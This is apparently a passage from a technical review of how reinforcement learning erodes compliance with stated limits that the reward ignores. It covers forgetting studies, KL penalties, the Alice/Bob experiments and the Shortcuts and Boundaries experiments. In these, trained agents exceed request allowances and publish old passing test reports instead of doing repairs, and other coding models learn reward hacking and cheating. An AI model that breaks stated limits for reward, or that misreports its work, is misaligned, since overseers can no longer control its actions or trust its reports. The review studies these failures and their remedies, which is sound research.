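Most of the evidence that such habits survive comes from research on *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns something new. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with rewards of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty.

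The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and tested the language models on six older benchmarks. One was IFEval, whose prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Among models that did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

In an experiment on what predicts forgetting, a small image network learned to tell even digits from odd ones and gradually forgot how to recognise clothing. The best predictor was the forward KL divergence from the original network, measured only on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with at most 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models it explained 71%. Fine-tuning the small network on labels that kept this divergence as low as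 possible caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

Reinforcement learning therefore seems to forget less because it stays close to the original model. The proposed reason it stays close is that it is *on-policy*, meaning that it learns from outputs the current model has just produced. On the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues compared two on-policy methods with two that used fixed data. One method of each kind also learned from wrong answers. The on-policy methods diverged less from the original model and forgot less, whereas learning from wrong answers made little difference.

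They also prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training ends at the always-successful policy closest to the original model. This policy is also the limit of the KL-regularised optimum as $\beta$ approaches zero. Geodesic's softmax model doesn't end there because of lock-in, so the theorem is better read as describing a tendency. The theorem also doesn't directly cover prompts outside training.

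*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with different tasks. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game, then tested each model on the tasks it had not been trained on, including two sets of safety prompts. The supervised models learned from correct answers written by a larger Llama model. The table gives the results in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

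| Model and training task | Gain, supervised | Average loss elsewhere, supervised | Gain, GRPO | Average loss elsewhere, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
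| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 in these runs, but removing it made little difference except in Llama models trained on instructions. Models trained with plain REINFORCE, which doesn't compare each reward with a group average, learned less but also forgot little in most cases. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data is what matters. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each epoch.

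The two teams explain this differently. Chen and colleagues picture a model's behaviour as a curve with several humps, one for old knowledge and another that can move toward the new task. In their simulation, reinforcement learning moves the second hump and leaves the first mostly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning moves probability from the old hump to the new target. But when the curve started with only one hump, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Even with two humps, it began to cause forgetting when the new task was far away.

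They also question whether divergence on the new task predicts forgetting well, since the correlation between the two was only 0.52 across their smaller models. When a small Qwen model learned knowledge questions from its own earlier correct answers, the divergence was 3.0 and it lost 14.0 points elsewhere. When the same model learned instruction following from the larger model's answers, the divergence was 47.8 but it lost only 6.2 points. Low divergence is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't measure what happened on other prompts.

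Averages can also hide the loss of one habit. The mean loss of 3.4 points over five tasks in the first row of the table could come from a loss of 17 points on one task and no change on the other four.

### When safety and success are independent

Refusing harmful requests is a good example of a constraint that mathematics training never raises. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derived a formula for how much such training should change it. They group a model's possible responses to a prompt into paths. Path $r$ succeeds with probability $g(r)$ and is safe with probability $s(r)$. At the KL-regularised optimum, each path's probability is its reference probability times $w(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta}$, rescaled to add up to 1. The change in the average safety is then

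$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[ws]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}.$$

Under Cho and colleagues' assumptions, the size of the right-hand side equals the size of the change exactly, though they present it as an upper bound. This is again the Price equation, with $\omega=w/\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]$. If safety and success are statistically independent across paths, the covariance is zero and average safety stays the same.

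They also give a bound for cases where independence fails, equal to the square root of the $\chi^2$ divergence between the optimum and the reference. This bound is weak. Suppose a share $p$ of the reference's paths always succeed, the rest always fail, and $\beta$ is very small. The bound is then about $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. Whenever the reference succeeds less than half the time, this is above 1, which is already the most a probability can change.

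To test the theory, Cho and colleagues compared models before and after training, using five sets of harmful prompts. Averaged over six models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points. For two models trained on worked examples, it rose by 24.8 points. Results on the largest set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, are less uniform:

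| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO, mathematics | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | REINFORCE++, mathematics | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
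| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 | 9.9% | 50.3% |

On these prompts, the average improvement comes entirely from two models that started out giving harmful answers most of the time. The three models that started from instruction-tuned versions, which already had some safety training, all gave harmful answers slightly more often. The increase for the 32-billion-parameter model is nearly four standard errors, though it didn't appear consistently on the four smaller sets. The other two increases are within the range of chance. Reinforcement learning still increased harmful answers far less than supervised fine-tuning from the same starting model, but the two used different training data.

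The experiments don't really test the independence assumption. No answer to a request for help with a crime could earn a reward for correct mathematics. If the reward is zero whatever the model writes, $w$ is the same for every path and the covariance is automatically zero. The formula then predicts no change, even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose harmful answers fell by up to 24.6 points. The prediction fails because the formula assumes that training optimised the model on every prompt, but the training objective covers only the prompts used in training.

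Reward is not independent of compliance when violating a constraint earns reward, as when an agent can pass the tests only by editing them. The safety results therefore provide little evidence about how training will affect that agent's compliance.

### A KL penalty on the wrong prompts

A KL penalty might seem to protect old habits directly, but trainers usually compute it on the current training prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that this is the wrong place to measure it. They prove that the fall in average reward on an old task is at most

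$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{old}}},$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and $\bar D_{\text{old}}$ is the average KL divergence per token on the old task's prompts. A model could stay close to its old behaviour on bug fixes while its summaries changed a great deal, and a penalty computed on bug fixes would not register the change. The bound is also demanding. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 percentage points requires a divergence of no more than 0.00002 per token.

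Luo and colleagues trained models that handle both images and text on five tasks in sequence, from medical questions to financial charts. They chose recent datasets because a model may already have seen older ones in pretraining, which could make forgetting look milder than it is. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average accuracies were:

| | Just after training on each task | After all five tasks |
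|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |

The penalty helped somewhat here, but it didn't consistently improve final accuracy across the three model sizes tested. The results for abilities that none of the five tasks trained directly are more relevant to an untrained constraint. The model's average across eleven other benchmark scores fell from 59.5% to 53.1% after GRPO without the penalty, and to 44.9% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting, but a loss of more than six points is hard to call negligible.

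The proposed remedy, Continual Policy Optimization, penalises further changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks. It ended with 67.3% average accuracy on the five tasks and 64.3% on the other benchmarks. But the list of protected parameters is empty during the first task, so the method can't directly protect habits the model had before training.

A strong enough KL penalty on the prompts being trained on can still preserve behaviour on other prompts. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics and then on instruction following. Without a penalty, the second stage sharply reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics. KL weights of 0.04 and 0.08 only delayed the loss. A weight of 0.12 largely prevented it but produced the smallest gains in instruction following. That weight is 120 times the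 0.001 that some recent recipes use.

### Alice and Bob

Training can also stop a model from using an ability that it still has. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* shows this with a deliberately artificial model. Barzdukas and colleagues took easy multiple-choice science questions and put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of each. The questions were otherwise identical. They then wrote answers for two characters:

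| | Questions labelled A | Questions labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | answers correctly | refuses |
| Bob | refuses | answers correctly |

Each answer began with the character's name. The team fine-tuned a small Gemma model on 1,500 such answers, split equally between the characters, until it began with each name about half the time under both labels. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers but not the name.

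The model learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original Gemma model's 0.65. On questions labelled B it fell from 0.40 to zero, because Alice refuses those. Training on label B instead did the reverse. The team measured accuracy by always taking the most likely token, which exaggerates small imbalances between the names. This is why the starting accuracy of 0.40 looks high for a model that is Alice half the time. With ordinary sampling, accuracy on label A rose from 0.30 to 0.60 in a preliminary run.

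A short calculation shows what drives the loss. Suppose a model mixes several policies with weights $w_i$, where policy $i$ earns an average reward $r_i$ in training and complies with probability $c_i$ on an unused prompt. In the replicator model, $w_i$ grows at the rate $\kappa w_i(r_i-\bar r)$, so overall compliance $C=\sum_i w_ic_i$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=\kappa\sum_i w_i(r_i-\bar r)c_i=\kappa\,\mathrm{Cov}_w(r,c).$$

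Cho and colleagues rely on success and safety being independent on the same prompt. On prompts that training never uses, compliance rises if the policies that earn more reward in training comply more on those unused prompts, and falls if they comply less. If we count a correct answer under label B as compliance, Alice has reward $r=0.6$ and compliance $c=0$, while Bob has $r=0$ and $c=0.6$. The covariance of $r$ and $c$ is −0.09, and training removes Bob. Likewise, if the policies that fix bugs best also tend to ignore word limits, training on bug fixes will erode compliance with word limits that it never tests.

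Staying close to the original model on the training prompts would not have preserved Bob, because any policy that always succeeds under label A, even the one closest to the original, must drop him on those prompts. A KL penalty would barely discourage this. Dropping one of two equally common behaviours adds only about 0.7 to the divergence, so with a weight of 0.04 the penalty would be about 0.03, compared with a gain of 0.30 in average reward.

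Accuracy under the label not used in training also fell to zero with Qwen, Llama and larger Gemma models, and when the team replaced the labels with two different kinds of question. In another version, the characters didn't give names but differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese. After training on label B, that model still occasionally switched back to English under label A and sometimes answered correctly. The team also built a model from twenty characters, each answering under three of six labels. Training on three labels selected the one character that answered under all three, and accuracy under the other three labels fell to zero.

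Another version prefixed each question with a year. Each character answered questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones, and the 2024 character dominated at first. Training on 2025 questions made the 2025 character dominant, and further training on 2026 questions made the 2026 character dominant. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. A developer who kept retraining this model on recent tasks would fix its failures on those tasks, but it would still fail on the next year's.

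These experiments show that training can eliminate good behaviour on prompts it never uses while the underlying ability survives. They don't measure how often this happens, because the team built the link between success on one label and refusal on the other into the fine-tuning data. Links between behaviours may be much weaker in a model that wasn't deliberately trained to have them. The team also found it hard to remove all the simplifications at once.

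Wei and colleagues found something similar in models that nobody had deliberately built this way. After training on instruction following, their models tended to open answers to mathematics problems with the word "Answer" instead of starting a derivation, and they solved fewer problems in 32 attempts. Forcing them to begin as the original model would increased the number of problems solved in both models tested, without any retraining. So part of the loss came from choosing a different opening, much as the Gemma model stopped choosing Bob. In the reverse test, forcing the new openings on the original models hurt one but had neutral or positive effects on the other.

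### Instruction following before and after training

The most direct evidence comes from testing whether models follow ordinary instructions before and after training on mathematics. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built MathIF, a benchmark of 420 mathematics problems with one to three added instructions, such as writing without commas or answering in Chinese. They trained four Qwen2.5 models either on about 40,000 mathematics problems using GRPO or on worked solutions from a stronger model. The table gives the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction.

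| Starting model | Before training | After GRPO | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10.0% | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| 7 billion | 16.0% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Math, 1.5 billion | 9.3% | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| Math, 7 billion | 9.8% | 7.9% | 8.1% |

All four models followed instructions less often after reinforcement learning, but only the model in the second row had a large drop, following them on 23 fewer prompts. The other three dropped by between two and eight prompts. None of these models followed instructions well to begin with, so the results may not apply to a model that follows them reliably.

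Longer reasoning may explain part of the decline. Fu and colleagues continued training a small reasoning model with different limits on answer length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction rose from 17.1% to 19.1%, but its mathematics score fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, that share fell to 14.3% and the mathematics score rose to 39.8%. The researchers suggest that a model loses track of an instruction when a lot of reasoning comes between the instruction and the final answer.

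Repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning raised instruction following in Qwen3-32B from 43.8% to 59.3%, though correctness fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. A model that violates an instruction after training may therefore still be able to follow it, and a reminder might restore some of its compliance.

Wei and colleagues found that compliance barely changed on average when they trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on mathematics. The model followed every instruction in 25.0% of its MathIF answers before training and 25.3% after. On ReasonIF, which applies instructions to the reasoning itself, the figure went from 23.9% to 23.5%. Correctness rose on both benchmarks, but the share of correct MathIF answers that also followed the instructions was about 26% before training and 25% after.

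On IFEval, whose prompts are not about mathematics, the chance that a single answer followed the instructions rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts with at least one compliant answer out of 32 fell by 9.8 points. The same pattern appeared with a second model and a second benchmark. On prompts where the model had sometimes complied, it moved toward always complying or never complying.

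Such a pattern can arise if training simply makes a model more consistent. Suppose it complies 80% of the time on one prompt and 5% on another, and training doubles the log-odds of compliance on both:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance on the first prompt | 80% | 94% |
| Compliance on the second prompt | 5% | 0.3% |
| Average compliance | 42.5% | 47.2% |
| Chance of complying at least once in 32 attempts, second prompt | 81% | 8% |

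This resembles lock-in, except that training never used either prompt. A developer who looked only at average compliance would see an improvement and miss that the model had nearly stopped obeying some instructions. Those instructions would also be harder to teach later, because so few compliant answers would remain to reward. Wei and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, so the size of the effect could vary between runs.

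Some developers now order their training stages according to which habits survive later stages. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), on reasoning models from NVIDIA, reports that rewarding only obedience to checkable instructions lowered scores for general answer quality. A badly written summary could earn full reward if it was under 300 words. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) therefore puts instruction-following training before training on human preferences. The preference training had a negligible effect on instruction-following scores. However, the reward in that stage comes from a model that judges the answers, and it may detect broken instructions that a program checking only the final answer to a mathematics problem would miss.

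## Training on tasks whose stated limits the reward ignores

In most experiments on how violations spread, the model exploited a flaw that no instruction mentioned. *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, which Xinjie Shen published in November 2026, tests unrewarded constraints more directly. Its prompts state the limits, its tools let the agent break them, and the reward ignores whether it does.

### Tasks where breaking a limit earns more

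Each task meets two conditions. The agent can complete it within the limits, and some violation earns more than any compliant rollout could:

$$\max_{y\ \text{compliant}}R(y)\;<\;\max_{y\ \text{violating}}R(y).$$

A program checks both conditions before training. It runs a compliant solution through the agent's own tools, calculates an upper bound on the reward a compliant solution can get, and then runs a violating solution whose reward exceeds that bound.

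Honest skill therefore can't close the gap completely, because even a perfect compliant agent would earn more by breaking the limit.

In the API task, the agent completes jobs by computing locally or by sending requests to an outside service, and it is allowed $A$ requests in total. An agent that has used $u$ requests breaks this limit if it starts a job that needs $q$ more and $u+q>A$, but the job still runs and its value still counts. Switching accounts doesn't reset the total. In a second resource task, Allocation, the agent spreads a limited budget over several periods.

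In the reporting task, Validation, the agent must repair something and publish a test report for the current version. The score depends on the report, so an agent can raise its score by publishing an old report that passed. This reward leaves out the constraint and is also a flawed measure of the work, whereas the reward in the resource tasks measures real work accurately.

Xinjie Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on tasks whose stated limits the reward ignored. One run of 128 updates used 256 tasks with eight rollouts each. Its 2,048 rollouts were half as many as Kojic and colleagues sampled for a single training step.

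### More work and more violations

The main test used 24 API tasks, each in a version with a restricted allowance and a version with a larger one. The model made 48 attempts at each version. The last column shows results for a model whose training reward penalized violations.

| | Untrained | Trained on task reward | Trained with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the restricted allowance | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
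| Broke it and beat the best compliant reward | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Work done, restricted allowance | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, larger allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on the task reward made the model more productive under both allowances. A developer who checked only the quality of its work would have seen steady improvement.

All three models reached the minimum goal in every restricted attempt, so a pass-or-fail reward for that goal would have given every rollout the same score and created no pressure to violate the limits. That pressure came from the extra reward for exceeding the minimum. With graded rewards, $s_v$ and $s_c$ become the average rewards of violating and compliant rollouts, and the covariance between reward and compliance keeps the same form.

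The number of attempts that broke the allowance rose from 13 before training to 36 afterwards. Violations that earned more than the maximum for a compliant attempt rose from six to 34, while the rest fell from seven to two, as we would expect if the reward selects among violations as well as between violation and compliance. The untrained model already broke the limit in about a quarter of attempts, so training had plenty of variation to select from. If $p_v$ were 27% on every task, 92% of groups of eight would contain both compliant and violating rollouts.

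On the reporting task, violations rose from 1 in 48 attempts to all 48. Actual repair work under the wider permission fell from 0.926 to 0.208 because the model published passing reports instead of making repairs.

### What "none observed" can establish

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* also reports that, on nine API tasks, the untrained model broke the limit in none of 36 attempts and the trained model broke it in 32 of 36. In a separate comparison on 12 other tasks, violations rose from none in 24 attempts to 21 in 24.

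If a model never violates a limit in $n$ independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on its violation probability is $1-0.05^{1/n}$. The bound is 8% for 36 attempts, 12% for 24, and 53% for a single task with four attempts.

Even these bounds are too optimistic, because the tasks were selected for having no violations. The nine tasks came from a set of 12, each attempted four times. If the true violation probability had been 7% on all 12, each would have had a 75% chance of showing no violations, so about nine would have shown none. In the separate comparison, the 12 tasks came from a set of 24, each attempted twice. A violation probability of 29% on every task would leave about half of them without a violation, and the untrained model's rate in the main test was close to that, at 27.1%.

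These results are what we would expect if the model already broke limits fairly often and training made it do so more. They don't show that training created violations from nothing. They also don't rule out a very low starting rate on particular tasks, since the habit could have spread from other tasks. But if the probability of a violation had been one in 100,000 per rollout on every task, a run of 2,048 rollouts would have had only about a 2% chance of containing at least one.

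A cleaner test would choose the tasks in advance and sample each one thousands of times before training, because a few dozen attempts without a violation aren't enough to distinguish a violation probability of 5% from one of 0.001%.

### When only a quarter of the tasks conflict

Real training data presumably contains many tasks where the limits don't get in the way. To imitate this, Xinjie Shen mixed restricted tasks with versions whose allowance was large enough that violating the limit could not raise the reward. Shen gave two models the same amount of training on the same 64 underlying tasks. The limit conflicted with the reward in 25% of the tasks for one model and in all of them for the other.

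| | 25% conflict | 100% conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable violations, API | 18.8% | 81.3% |
| Profitable violations, Allocation | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| API work under the larger allowance | 0.999 | 0.983 |

The replicator model predicts the API result fairly well. With a quarter as many conflicts, the log-odds of a profitable violation should rise about a quarter as far. Starting from the untrained model's 12.5%, that would give 25%, or 12 of the 48 attempts, compared with the nine observed.

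If this is right, a low share of conflict tasks delays violations but doesn't prevent them. Results from longer training on the 25% mixture support this. After 128 updates, profitable violations reached 97.9% on API tasks and 83.3% on Allocation.

The ordinary tasks may have given so little protection because the model soon had little left to learn from them. The figures for work show that the 25% model had almost reached the maximum on API tasks with a large allowance by the first comparison, so a growing share of the learning signal may have come from the conflict tasks. The ordinary tasks also reward heavy use of the outside service, which is fine there but could carry over to prompts that forbid it. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

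### Putting the limit into the reward

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any rollout that breaks the limit. Let $R_v^*$ be the best violating reward and $R_c^*$ the best compliant one. The best compliant rollout then has the highest total reward exactly when

$$\lambda>R_v^*-R_c^*.$$

In one of Shen's release tasks, the best compliant solution scored 0.87 and a violating solution scored 0.91. If no violating solution scored higher, any penalty above 0.04 would make compliance the better strategy.

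However, an agent in training may be far from the best strategy of either kind. With the penalty, the covariance between reward and compliance becomes

$$p_v(1-p_v)(s_c-s_v+\lambda),$$

where $s_c$ and $s_v$ are the average rewards before the penalty. Training favors compliance on average only if $\lambda$ is larger than the average gap $s_v-s_c$. Suppose the agent's compliant attempts at that release task average 0.6 and its violating ones 0.8. A penalty of 0.1 is more than enough to make the ideal strategy compliant, but the updates would still push toward violation.

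The gap is largest when honest attempts fail. *hacktrace* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with a penalty for detected cheating. With a penalty weight below 1, a successful cheat that the detector caught could still score higher than an honest failure. At a weight of 1, cheating rates were still 30% to 39% after 120 steps, while stronger penalties suppressed cheating. Imperfect detection raises the required penalty further, because when only detected violations are penalized, violating can still earn more reward on average than complying. The same is true in the law and economics models of deterrence that *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI.

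Xinjie Shen used a penalty of 1, far above the gap in the release example, and a checker that reads the full history of the agent's actions. The model trained with this penalty from the start exceeded the restricted API allowance in 8.3% of attempts, less often than the untrained model, and did slightly more work. When the allowance was larger, it used more than the restricted amount in 93.8% of attempts, compared with 68.8% for the untrained model, so it had not simply learned to make fewer requests. On the reporting task, a model trained with the penalty had no violations in 48 restricted attempts and completed 80.8% of the repair work, while the one trained without it completed 7.2%.

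The penalty worked less well on a model that had already learned to violate. Shen continued training one such model in two ways, with and without the penalty:

| Attempts out of 48 that broke the limit | Continued without penalty | Continued with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| API | 44 | 34 |
| Allocation | 43 | 31 |

The factor $p_v(1-p_v)$ may explain the slow start. If 44 of 48 rollouts violate the limit, about half of all groups of eight contain no compliant rollout. The penalty has no effect in such a group, because it lowers every reward equally. Longer training might have reduced violations further, but the slow start is a good reason to include a penalty from the beginning.

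The training also affected other kinds of task. Shen tested the models trained on API and Allocation tasks on 32 new release tasks, in which the rules for publishing change partway through. All the models did the work perfectly, but the untrained model followed the rules in 67.2% of attempts, the model trained on task reward in 53.1%, and the one trained with the penalty in 89.1%. Training that rewarded excess requests seems to have made the model somewhat worse at following unrelated rules about evidence and approval. The mathematics training that Cho and colleagues studied had mostly small effects on refusals, but mathematics problems don't reward breaking a stated limit. The decline Shen found didn't appear on a harder set of release tasks that combined changing rules with resource limits, where the untrained model complied in 27 of 64 attempts and the model trained on task reward in 29.

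### How normalisation can cancel a penalty

A penalty that is large enough on paper can lose much of its force when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyse this problem. Suppose the total reward is $S=\lambda_R R-\lambda_C C$, where $R$ is the task reward and $C$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Let $Z_R$ and $Z_C$ be the task reward and the violation after each has been standardised within the group. The GRPO advantage is then

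$$A=\lambda_R\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\,Z_R-\lambda_C\frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}\,Z_C,$$

where $\sigma_R$, $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_S$ are the group's standard deviations. The trainer chose the weights $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_C$, but the update uses weights that also depend on how much each quantity happens to vary in that group. Raising $\lambda_C$ usually raises $\sigma_S$ too, which shrinks the weight on the task reward and offsets part of the intended increase in the penalty.

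Take the earlier group of 16 in which the one violation and eight of the 15 compliant rollouts succeeded, and subtract a penalty from the violation:

| Penalty | Advantage of the violation | Gap between a compliant success and a compliant failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.88 | 2.02 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | −2.36 | 1.64 |
| 4 | −3.37 | 1.02 |
| 8 | −3.74 | 0.53 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 8 makes the violation's advantage less than four times as negative, and at this group size the advantage cannot fall below −3.87. The higher penalty also removes about three quarters of the group's signal that teaches the agent to succeed.

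Girgis and colleagues standardise the task reward and each violation separately, then combine them with the chosen weights. They also adjust the weights during training, raising a constraint's weight while its violations exceed a target rate. In a grid game, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, their method satisfied the constraints better than combining the rewards before standardising them, with equal or better task performance. It doesn't optimise the original weighted sum exactly, because each component is rescaled separately.

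An experiment with larger penalties suggests that the problem matters in practice. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained agents on ordinary requests, such as cleaning up files, where acting without checking first occasionally causes irreversible damage. About 12% of episodes contained a hidden hazard. The reward penalised the damage, so this was a rewarded constraint, but each check slightly reduced the reward, and the task designers made sure that acting directly earned more on average. The table shows how often agents caused harm when the hazard was present.

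| | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 91.6% | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| GRPO | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| GRPO, negative rewards multiplied by 8 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 81.6% | 56.9% |

Ordinary GRPO trained the agents toward the behavior with the higher average reward. With the negative rewards multiplied by eight, checking should have received more reward than not checking on a typical task, but all three agents still caused harm more often than before training. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the standardisation. Slow learning may also have contributed, since the runs lasted only 40 steps and the untrained agents rarely avoided the harm.

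Their own method, TAP, gives the worst rollouts in each group exponentially more weight. It reduced harm in all three models, but harm remained common. They also tested a version of the adjustable penalty that Girgis and colleagues proposed, and harm stayed between 96.8% and 99.1% on these tasks. Standardising components separately therefore doesn't guarantee that a penalty will work when violations usually go unpunished.

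### Other models and other environments

The rise from 13 to 36 violations in 48 attempts is too large to attribute to chance in testing, but chance in training is harder to rule out because each comparison used one trained model per method. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* also has a single author and tested one 4-billion-parameter model in environments designed to reward violations. It shows that stated limits can fail to protect compliance when they conflict with reward, but not how often such conflicts occur in ordinary training data. No other team appears to have repeated the experiments yet.

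The closest comparable study, *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026), trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on system-administration and customer-service tasks. The rules included checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that someone had just refused. Models trained only on outcomes solved the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. Adding a penalty for each forbidden action brought violations close to zero without lowering success. In a separate test with real terminal commands, the penalty cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, though the model rarely solved those tasks with or without it.

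This supports putting constraints in the reward, but a comparison between two trained models doesn't show that outcome rewards increased violations. Besides adding a penalty, Li and Shi normalised it separately from the outcome reward, rewarded required steps such as checking a precondition, and showed the model a few compliant examples at the start. When they used a penalty without an outcome reward, the model learned to do nothing.

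Much larger models can also learn to exploit their rewards. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of exploitable coding environments. Both reliably learned to hack, and the hacking generalized to environments with a different structure. These experiments tested flawed rewards, so they don't show how larger models treat explicit limits.

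In a more direct study of conflicts between a limit and a task, OpenAI researchers trained a model on synthetic documents about tasks that a constraint makes impossible to finish. Some documents described a grader that rewards covertly breaking the constraint, and others described one that rewards admitting failure. The model's honesty in later tests depended on which behavior it had learned to expect the grader to reward. Reinforcement learning mainly made the model more sensitive to what the grader rewards. If this effect is common, training on one kind of conflict could weaken compliance with quite different limits, because part of what the model learns is to look for what earns reward.

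Larger models may start with much lower violation probabilities. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 44 released model versions the same coding test 60 times each. GPT-5.5 cheated every time, while GPT-6.1 Sol and the three Claude 5.5 models never did. The difference is real, but 60 attempts without cheating are still consistent with a violation probability of up to 4.9%. At that rate, a training run the size of Shen's would contain about 100 violations that the reward could reinforce.
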